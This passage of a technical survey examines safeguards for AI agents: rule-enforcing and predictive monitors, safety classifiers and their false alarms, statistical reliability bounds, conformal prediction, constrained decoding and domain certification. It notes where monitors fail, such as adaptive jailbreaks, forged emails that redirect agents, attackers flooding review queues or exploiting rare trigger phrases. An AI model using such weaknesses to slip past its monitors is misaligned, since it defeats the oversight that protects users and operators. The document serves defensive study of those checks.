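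### Writing the rules

Engineers can also write a rule as a trigger, a condition and a response instead of a formula, as in *AgentSpec* (2025). For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount is above a limit, the software asks the user to confirm. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found a runtime overhead in milliseconds only for AgentSpec, though Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also report timings for theirs.

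Translating a written policy into rules is harder than checking the rules. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time on the planning benchmark where at most about a third of the translations kept their meaning. A syntax check would therefore miss most of the errors. In the shop's rule, writing "eventually verified(o)" instead of "once verified(o)" would produce a valid formula that permits a refund before the identity check.

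He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark writing and checking rules that a language model had drafted. When they audited their results, they still found wrong rules to correct and missing ones to add.

### Predicting violations

Some dangers build up over many steps, and a monitor that waits for the last step may act too late. Predictive monitors estimate the chance of a future violation and intervene early. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

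Their monitor describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In their example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of staying safe from a given state is the average of that probability over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

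Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tried this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

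Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents nearly all the unsafe runs, but also more than four fifths of the tasks it would otherwise complete. Warning the agent lets it complete most of those tasks but leaves about a third of the unsafe runs, because the agent can ignore the warning.

They also tested the monitor on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but at a threshold that also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At the only threshold without false alarms, warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation. The shortest of these is too short to be useful, because the monitor takes about a tenth of a second to run. For the household agent, stored results cut the delay from 430 milliseconds to under 50.

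The method can provide a statistical guarantee on the estimated probabilities, but these experiments used too few runs to get one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, while the guarantee needs at least 185 for driving and 530 for household tasks, and sometimes far more. The guarantee also assumes that the few recorded facts capture everything relevant about the past. If an email changes what the agent is trying to do and none of the facts reflect this, the estimate will be wrong.

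In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) suggests using language models to predict likely next events. When the predictions prove unreliable, the monitor would discard them and go back to checking what has actually happened.

### What blocking does to completed tasks

An agent that can't take a forbidden action may find a permitted way to finish, give up, or break a different rule. Sah and colleagues measured this with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and shop tasks. A second copy of the same model checked each proposed action and could reject it. In one setting, the second copy intercepted 94% of the proposals that broke the rules, yet the agents rarely completed more than 5% of tasks without a violation.

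The data don't show that enforcement reduces safe task completion, though Dantas and colleagues present the result as evidence that it does, with very low certainty. The agents safely completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks without any checker, and between 0% and 4.7% with a checker that knew the rules. The models were bad at following the rules in both cases. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the checker.

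Violations can also be common even when the interception rate is high. With the rule-aware checker in place, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of the shop tasks but still broke a rule in almost all of those runs. The checker was a language model, which can misjudge an action. The software also let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs, so it explains little of the result.

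He and colleagues found that guardrails reduced performance more clearly with stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the shop tasks without guardrails, and between 35% and 45% with each of three existing kinds. Counting only runs that broke no rule, it still completed more tasks without a guardrail (46.5%) than with any of the three.

Their own monitor blocks every action that would break a formal rule and also shows the agent which steps of the verified plan remain. With it, the same model completed 90.4% of the shop tasks without a violation. The plan seems to help by giving the agent a permitted next step, which a refusal alone does not. Writing a new plan at each turn of a conversation adds to the cost. An airline task cost $0.80 with Opus 4.6, compared with $0.32 without safeguards.

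The plan doesn't always help. With it, Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of tasks with files and documents, down from 30.2% without it, although the share completed without a violation rose from 11.6% to 18.6%.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a different method, which steers the model towards a permitted action while the model is still writing the tool call. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

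### Classifiers as monitors

Formal rules can't define what counts as help with building a chemical weapon, so companies train classifiers to recognise it, and the only guarantee is a measured error rate. Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. The system was trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

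The classifier in that design saw only the answer, so it could miss content that the model had disguised at the user's request, a weakness Glukhov and colleagues had analysed in theory. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained classifiers that read the answer together with the prompt.

To reduce the computation needed, they added a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the language model already computes while writing. The probe scores each token, and the software averages its recent scores so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. If the average is too high, a larger classifier also reads the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether to refuse. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

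The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
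| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well supported. There is weaker evidence that the last system is harder to break than the first. At the first system's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers also worked on different models, and their attempts weren't independent.

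On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. Rates like this don't carry over to new attacks, because many defences have stopped a smaller share of attacks than claimed once testers adapted their attacks to them. The refusal rate is more dependable, since ordinary users aren't trying to trigger the classifier. It includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so the system refused at most 0.05% of traffic by mistake.

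### False alarms over long tasks

A false alarm rate that is acceptable for single answers can be too high for an agent, because false alarms add up over many steps, as the agent's own errors do. If a monitor raises a false alarm on a harmless step with probability q, and the steps are independent, it interrupts a harmless task of n steps at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1% and n = 200, this is about 18%.

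| False alarms per step | Tasks interrupted, 20 steps | Tasks interrupted, 200 steps | Tasks interrupted, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 86.6% | almost all |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

To interrupt at most 1% of 200-step tasks, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in 20,000 steps. False alarms interrupt fewer tasks if they cluster. However they are distributed, the share of tasks interrupted can't exceed n × q, the number of steps times the false-alarm rate per step, which is 20% in the example.

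False alarms also make the real ones harder to notice. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, each with 200 steps, and 20 of those 200,000 steps are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful steps raises 19 correct alarms. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless steps, it raises about 200 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. Employees who review the alarms may get used to clicking "approve".

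A monitor for an exact rule, like the one on identity checks, applies the rule as written. It can still block a refund that a customer deserves if the rule is too strict or the identity tool fails.

### Safe fallbacks

A car can usually brake, but an agent has no equally simple action that is always safe. Stopping can itself cause the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. If the household robot has already left the kitchen with the stove on, halting it leaves the stove unattended. Yang and Wang give a similar example of a car that brakes suddenly on a clear highway because of a false alarm.

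The shop's agent can get stuck halfway too. Suppose it replaces a broken mug by cancelling the old order and then placing a new one. If the monitor stops it between the two steps, the customer has neither order. If the agent stops after sending a refund but before recording it, another agent may send the refund again.

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses to an alarm: bringing the system to a low-risk stop, switching to a backup, and continuing with reduced abilities. For the shop, a low-risk stop means ordinary software completes or reverses any half-finished change. A backup could be an employee who takes over the conversation. With reduced abilities, the agent could still answer questions but no longer make payments.

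As with the car's brakes, the system has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. The monitor should therefore check the whole replacement before the agent cancels the old order, when doing nothing is still harmless. The fallback also needs enough capacity. If false alarms send 180 of the 1,000 daily tasks to employees who can handle 100, the backlog grows by 80 a day. An attacker could make it grow faster by sending emails designed to set off the monitor.

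## Statistical evidence from samples of inputs

To plan for a backlog, the shop needs to know how often its monitor raises false alarms and how often its agent makes mistakes. Nobody can calculate these rates from the model's weights, so the shop has to measure them on a sample of emails. A few hundred emails are enough to find common failures, but ruling out rare ones takes far more.

### What a clean test run proves

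Suppose the agent decides wrongly on a share p of emails. It handles one randomly drawn email correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independently drawn emails with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a run without a single error is unlikely. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

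p ≈ 3/n.

To claim with 95% confidence that at most one decision in 200 is wrong, the staff would have to grade 600 emails and find no errors. The 95% means that the method gives a limit below the true error rate at most one time in 20.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. For any number of failures, statisticians use the Clopper–Pearson method from 1934, which sets the limit at the value of p that would give a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a study of when language models should decline to answer, shows how loose the limits are for small samples. No failures in 41 tests gave a limit of 7%, and none in 22 gave 13%. Six failures in 22 gave a limit of 47%, although the observed rate was 27%.

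| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day still possible at a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

### The argument against testing for one in a billion

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand copies.

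In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also explained why a popular workaround, having separate teams write several versions of a program, doesn't solve the problem. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10¹⁰ hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and confirming independence at these rates takes as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

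Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Part of their argument concerns what a clean record says about the future. If all failure rates seemed equally likely before testing, then after n clean tests the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m = n, this probability is about one half, so a million clean tests justify only even odds that the next million will be clean. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that other evidence, such as a careful development process or the record of similar products, was strong enough to supply the confidence that testing could not.

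### What cheap automated queries change

Language models can be much cheaper to test than aircraft, because software can send prompts to many copies at once. If each test costs a tenth of a cent, three million tests cost $3,000 and three billion cost $3 million. A large AI company could afford either, so sample size alone no longer rules out testing for very low failure rates.

People can't read three billion answers, so an automatic grader has to check them. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, a run in which it finds none gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n, provided the miss rate is accurate. If it also wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 100,000, people have to review 30,000 flagged answers to confirm that none of them is a real failure.

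Being able to run millions of tests also doesn't make them independent or realistic. Three million rewordings of the same 100 complaints are much weaker evidence than three million complaints from different customers. The shop can't sample emails from next year's customers, no matter how many test emails it generates.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

In a test without failures, some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others, and the 3/n rule ignores this information. A model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it on the ten-thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a specified behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of prompts to predict the highest in a much larger one.

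1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the sample.
2. Convert each p into the score −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. One prompt in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If these scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its remaining size. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60.

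Statistical theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values of a random quantity follow one of three types of distribution, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used samples of up to 1,000 to forecast results for larger sets. In most of these tests, they measured the model's probability of producing one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to the whole sample. The table converts their average errors into factors, so "50" means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

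| Quantity forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 20 | 320 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% were. The average error was much larger because some forecasts were far off, mostly when the true probabilities were tiny. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

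A smaller test sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key word from the instructions. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, with forecasts off by 5 percentage points on average.

Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If each prompt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 prompts is about 63%.

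These forecasts don't come with a confidence level, so they can't replace an upper limit. The tests also extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, while predicting a day with a billion requests from a sample of 1,000 would require extrapolating by a factor of a million. And the small and large sets came from the same source, with no attacker changing tactics in response to the model.

### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

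The shop can draw its sample from past emails, but a company testing a new model may have no record of real use. It can instead write a program that generates random prompts and certify the model for prompts from that program. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this for bias in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the gender or race of the person described, added the same random prefix to both, and checked whether the answers showed bias. From 50 random prefixes per pair, they calculated 95% limits on the probability of an unbiased result.

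For the model Vicuna-7B and 250 pairs that differed in gender, the average limits were:

| Random prefix | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 93% | 100% |
| Mixtures of known jailbreaks | 90% | 99% |
| A known jailbreak with noise added to its embeddings | 73% | 89% |

The 93% in the first row is the best result 50 samples can give, even for a perfectly unbiased model, because the limits are two-sided and 0.025^(1/50) is about 0.93. The certificate also depends on the program that judges bias, which agreed with people in 76% of cases.

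The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many prompts the program can generate. Fifty samples give the same limits for the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prefixes of 20 tokens as for a thousand prefixes. But the certificate covers the average prefix, and Chaudhary and colleagues state that their distributions don't represent the worst case.

Later work extends the method to other properties. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) uses questions generated from databases of medical and general knowledge, with distracting text added. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies whole conversations. In one version, a simulated attacker moves closer to a harmful question when the model answers and steps back when it refuses. For the worst model tested, the lower limit on the chance of a catastrophic answer was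 as high as 70%.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing such distributions. It finds with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under adversarial prompts. This result combines random sampling of prompts with a tool, introduced in *BEAVER* (2025), that bounds the probability of a bad answer to each sampled prompt. *BEAVER* applies the same combination to 300 prompts per task. If the tool can't determine in time whether a prompt is risky, *BEAVER* counts it as safe, so its estimate of the risky share can be too low but not too high, apart from sampling error.

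It is easier to show with a small sample that a model fails often than that it rarely fails. If a model fails on 20 of 50 prompts, a tester can be confident that its failure rate is above 25%. If it fails on none, the tester can conclude only that the rate is below about 6%.

### Reliability over future requests

A customer-service manager may want to know the chance that the agent handles the next 100 requests without a mistake. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, HIP-LLM, for estimating this. If a model succeeds at each task independently with probability θ, it succeeds at all of the next n tasks with probability θⁿ. Since θ is unknown, the method averages θⁿ over the values of θ that are plausible given the test results.

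The calculation needs an opinion about θ from before the tests, called a prior. In the simplest version, the prior works like a set of imaginary test results. With α imaginary successes, β imaginary failures and C real successes in N tests, the expected chance of success on the next task is

(α + C)/(α + β + N).

Suppose the shop's agent passes 50 tests out of 50. An optimist who starts with 19 imaginary successes and one failure estimates its success rate at 69/70, or 98.6%. A sceptic who starts with five of each estimates 55/60, or 91.7%. With 5,000 clean tests, both estimates would be at least 99.9%, because the data outweigh the prior. HIP-LLM reports a range over many priors instead of picking one.

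The method also groups related tasks, so results on one kind of Python problem affect the estimate for another kind. It then weights each group by how often users request those tasks. Software engineers call this distribution of tasks the operational profile.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried it on four models with two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. The expected chance of success on the next task was between 80% and 87%, but the chance of succeeding on every task dropped sharply for longer runs. With a fixed 85% chance per task, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 20%. The result for GPT-4o is doubtful because the paper's accuracy scores for that model, weighted by the paper's task mix, give about 68%, well below the reported range.

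The operational profile in this experiment came from benchmark sizes, not real use. HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore exclude agents, because an agent's earlier actions affect its later inputs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a sample to determine when a model's answer is too uncertain to rely on. It produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps. Suppose the agent can decide to refund, replace or refuse, and the shop accepts a 10% chance that the right decision isn't in the set.

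1. The staff find the right decision for 999 past emails that nobody used to train the model. These are the calibration items.
2. For each email, they record a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right decision. A high score means the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For each new email, the software keeps every decision whose score is no higher than the threshold.

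With n calibration items and an error target α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n = 999 and α = 0.1, so the position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

The proof uses only symmetry. If the new email comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its right decision is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (assuming no ties). So there is a 90% probability that it is among the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the right decision. This guarantee holds for any model, because a bad model gets larger sets.

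Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the software keeps every decision with a probability of at least 30%. For the broken mug, the model gives 55% to a refund, 35% to a replacement and 10% to a refusal. The set contains the refund and the replacement, and an employee chooses between them. If only one decision remains, the agent could act on its own. But the 90% applies to all emails together, and the error rate among emails with a single decision can be higher than 10%.

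For open-ended answers, which have no short list of options to choose from, a related method called conformal risk control sets a confidence threshold below which the model declines to answer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested several ways of setting this threshold. One of them produced 51 certificates, 47 of which were for JSON output. With error limits of 10% or less, there were almost no certificates for answering questions, classifying texts or finding names in them. No threshold can meet the limit if even the model's most confident answers are wrong too often.

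Where a threshold existed, the results depended heavily on the task. With a 10% error limit, Qwen2.5-14B answered 65% of 600 JSON requests and made no errors. When finding names with a 40% error limit, it answered 97% of requests and was wrong on 26%. If the shop only cares whether the JSON is valid, a program can check that exactly, without statistics.

A confidence threshold can also determine when to call a larger model. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) lets a compressed model handle a patient only if its confidence is high enough, and limits how often it disagrees with the larger model on those patients. If no threshold passes the test, every patient goes to the larger model. Testing several thresholds on the same data makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so each needs a stricter test. With 20 thresholds, the upper bound on the disagreement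 rate after n cases without a disagreement is about 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Average and worst-case failure rates

All these methods estimate an average over a distribution of inputs. Suppose one refund agent has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any email. Another always fails on emails that contain a certain phrase, and only on those, and the phrase appears in one email in a million. Both agents have the same average failure rate, and the same test would approve both. Someone who knows the phrase can make the second agent fail with one email, but would need about a million emails to make the first one fail.

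More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. Agarwal's finite-test argument implies that nobody can rule out such a phrase by examining only the model's outputs. Testing in every bin of an operational design domain spreads the tests more evenly but leaves nearly all the emails in each bin untested. Measuring elicitation probabilities would distinguish the two agents if the sample included the phrase, but a sample of 1,000 is unlikely to include it.

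The system can also meet its average guarantee while serving one group of customers badly. Suppose 80% of emails are in English, and the conformal set contains the right decision for 95% of those but only 70% of the rest. The overall figure is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, exactly as promised. The shop can fix this by calibrating each language separately if it has enough graded emails in every language, but it can't do the same for a group it doesn't know about.

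### When future inputs differ from the sample

The guarantees hold for future inputs only if they resemble the sample. *Science of Safe AI* notes that in medicine each new patient may fall outside the distribution that a model learned from. How much a change matters depends on how much more common some inputs become. If no kind of input becomes more than w times as common as before, then

new failure rate ≤ w × old failure rate.

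Suppose the shop has shown that the agent makes a mistake on at most one email in 1,000. If no kind of email becomes more than five times as common, the new error rate is at most one in 200. But an attacker can make this factor, w, enormous. A forged note with a particular wording might have had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ last month and make up half of all emails this month, and the formula then gives no useful limit.

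A change of users can greatly change a model's average score, even without an attacker. In the scores that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report, GPT-4o got 91% on one of two reading benchmarks and 55% on the other. If nine tasks in ten resemble the first benchmark, its average is 87%. If nine in ten resemble the second, its average is 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change in the mix lowers the average only from 89% to 85%.

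Reweighting can correct for this. Suppose the agent errs on 2% of emails about gifts and 0.2% of the rest. If gifts rise from a tenth of emails to half of them in December, the shop can predict that the overall error rate will rise from 0.38% to 1.1%. This requires that the original sample include enough gift emails, that the estimate of the new mix be good, and that December's gift emails be like June's. Reweighting can't help with a kind of email that the sample didn't include.

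**Adaptive methods** adjust the threshold as the shop grades new emails. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one for conformal prediction in 2021. With a 10% error target, the software loosens the threshold by nine small steps each time the set misses the right decision, and tightens it by one step each time the set includes it. If the error rate stayed above 10%, the threshold would loosen until the set contained every decision and couldn't miss. If the rate stayed below 10%, the threshold would tighten until errors returned. The long-run error rate therefore approaches 10% for any sequence of emails, including one chosen by an attacker.

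But the shop has to find out the right decision for each email, and it may never learn whether the mug was broken. The guarantee also counts every error equally, whatever it costs, so an attacker could concentrate the allowed errors on the most expensive orders. In one test of adaptation, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* moved a model from finding names in news articles to finding them in social-media posts. The model stayed within a 40% error limit but declined to answer 44% of the time.

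**Including attacks in the sample** extends a certificate to those attacks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives error limits for models that grade other models' answers, and the limits are useful on a collection of jailbreak attempts. The distribution may contain any attack, but it must be the same in use as during certification. Wang and colleagues simulate an attacker who reacts to refusals, so their certificate covers that one strategy against the model, and an attacker who tries something else is outside the distribution.

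A model update invalidates the old tests even if the customers stay the same, because those tests measured a different function. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* requires a new calculation on newly graded answers after any change to the model that produces the answers or to its sampling settings. Retesting after each update is practical for modest claims. The shop receives 1,000 emails a day, so in three days it can collect the 3,000 it needs for a limit of one in 1,000. A limit of one in a million would take over eight years of emails, and the shop would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

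The shop can save some of the grading by running the old and new models on the same emails. The new model can fail where the old one succeeded only if their decisions differ, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of emails on which they differ.

Software can check whether two refund decisions match even when the correct decision is unknown. If the old and updated models agree on all 3,000 randomly drawn emails, the update adds at most about one failure per 1,000 emails, with 95% confidence. The comparison is less useful for written replies, because two good replies rarely have the same wording and someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

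## Bounds on outputs that hold for every prompt

The statistical guarantees above depend on which emails arrive, so an attacker can void them by wording an email in a new way. A guarantee about the model's output can avoid this problem, as the cap on refunds does. Software can also rule out some text answers completely and put an upper limit on the probability of others, whatever the prompt.

### Constrained decoding

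Constrained decoding edits the probabilities from which a language model's next token is drawn. The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid texts. Before each draw, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to one.

Suppose the shop wants each decision as a short JSON record whose only field contains "refund", "replace" or "refuse". Once the model has written "ref", the software allows only tokens that lead to "refund" or "refuse". Even if a forged note would otherwise make the model 99.9% likely to write a poem there, the software blocks it. Every finished output therefore has the required format, whatever the prompt, and the proof doesn't depend on the model's weights.

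This guarantee does not cover whether the output ends or what it means, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026). A record with a free-text field could run until the token limit cuts it off, leaving it invalid. The software must also implement the grammar exactly. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) distinguishes between software that accepts a format without an error, software whose outputs comply in tests, and software that permits exactly the valid records. Only the last kind provides the guarantee, and it is hard to confirm that software is of this kind because a format can allow infinitely many records.

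Masking costs little. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, report speeds close to those of unconstrained decoding.

The bigger limitation is that a format guarantee doesn't cover meaning. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a record in the right format can still be factually false. For the shop, "refund" and "refuse" are both valid outputs, regardless of which one the customer deserves.

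Software can add some facts to the grammar if it can look them up. Zhang and colleagues update the grammar while the model writes, so that it can refer only to things that exist. In one test without this restriction, all 90 database queries written by a small model named a column that wasn't in the database, an error the restriction makes impossible. The method reduced throughput by 11% to 18% compared with a standard grammar engine. The shop could use the method to accept only order numbers that belong to the customer, although the model could still pick the wrong order. *ChopChop* (2025) goes further by enforcing properties of what a program means, but *AGDecode* (2026) notes that such checks are much more complex and slower than grammar checks.

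Masking also changes how likely the valid texts are. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. If a model assigns equal probability to all 32 possible strings, limiting it to the 17 valid ones should give each a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model instead picks the first digit with even odds, and if that digit is 0, the mask forces the rest. It therefore writes 00000 half the time, 16 times as often as the 1/32 without the mask. If 00000 stood for a harmful answer, the mask would have made that answer more likely.

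Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to correct for this. By a standard measure of distance, it brings the probabilities four to five times closer to the right ones than masking alone, and it takes at most 25% longer.

The distortion can also make answers worse. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, let the model write an unconstrained draft and applied the grammar only to a final version based on it. On school mathematics problems, this raised a small model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that constraining only the final answer generally improves it.

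### A guide model that never sees the prompt

No grammar can define "replies about orders and refunds". Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a second language model in place of the grammar. This guide model is small, and its training text comes only from the permitted domain. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

1. The main model L writes an answer y to the prompt x. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives L(y|x), the probability of the whole answer.
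2. The guide model G computes G(y), the probability that it would write the same answer. G receives the answer but not the prompt.
3. If N is the number of tokens in the answer, the software accepts the answer when log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN. The developer chooses k.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

Suppose L gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. For a reply about a refund, G gives each token 0.05, so the ratio of L to G is 2 per token, or 1 bit. For advice on tax fraud, G gives each token 0.01, so the ratio is 10 per token, or 3.3 bits. With k = 2 bits per token, the software accepts the reply and rejects the advice.

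Let M be the whole system, including the rejection step. The theorem is that for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × T × G(y).

If the rule rejects y for this prompt, M never returns it. If the rule accepts y, then L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). Each attempt produces y with probability L(y|x), and M makes at most T attempts, so the bound holds in both cases.

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the bound is the same for an honest question, a jailbreak or a forged note. Erase-and-check covers only prompts that add a few tokens to a request its filter detects. For the tax advice with one attempt, the bound is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

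An attacker would normally look for a prompt that makes L very likely to write the forbidden text, such as "Repeat after me" followed by the text. Against VALID, such a prompt fails because it raises L(y|x) while G(y) stays the same, so the software rejects the answer. The attacker needs a prompt that makes the text just unlikely enough to pass.

The bound gets tighter with length only if the tokens have a low enough probability under G. With k = 2, each token multiplies the bound by four times its probability under G. At an average probability of 0.01, the bound shrinks 25-fold per token. At 0.3, it grows and soon exceeds 1.

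### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains:

| Permitted domain | Main model | Guide model | Forbidden test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2B | 34 million weights | Film reviews, the Bible and other prose |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2B | 109 million weights | News on other subjects, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8B | 184 million weights | Questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography |

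They first set k so that the false rejection rate was 10%. In all three domains, 95% of the forbidden texts then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical system, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude lower than the probability the main model assigned to the same text after an ordinary prompt.

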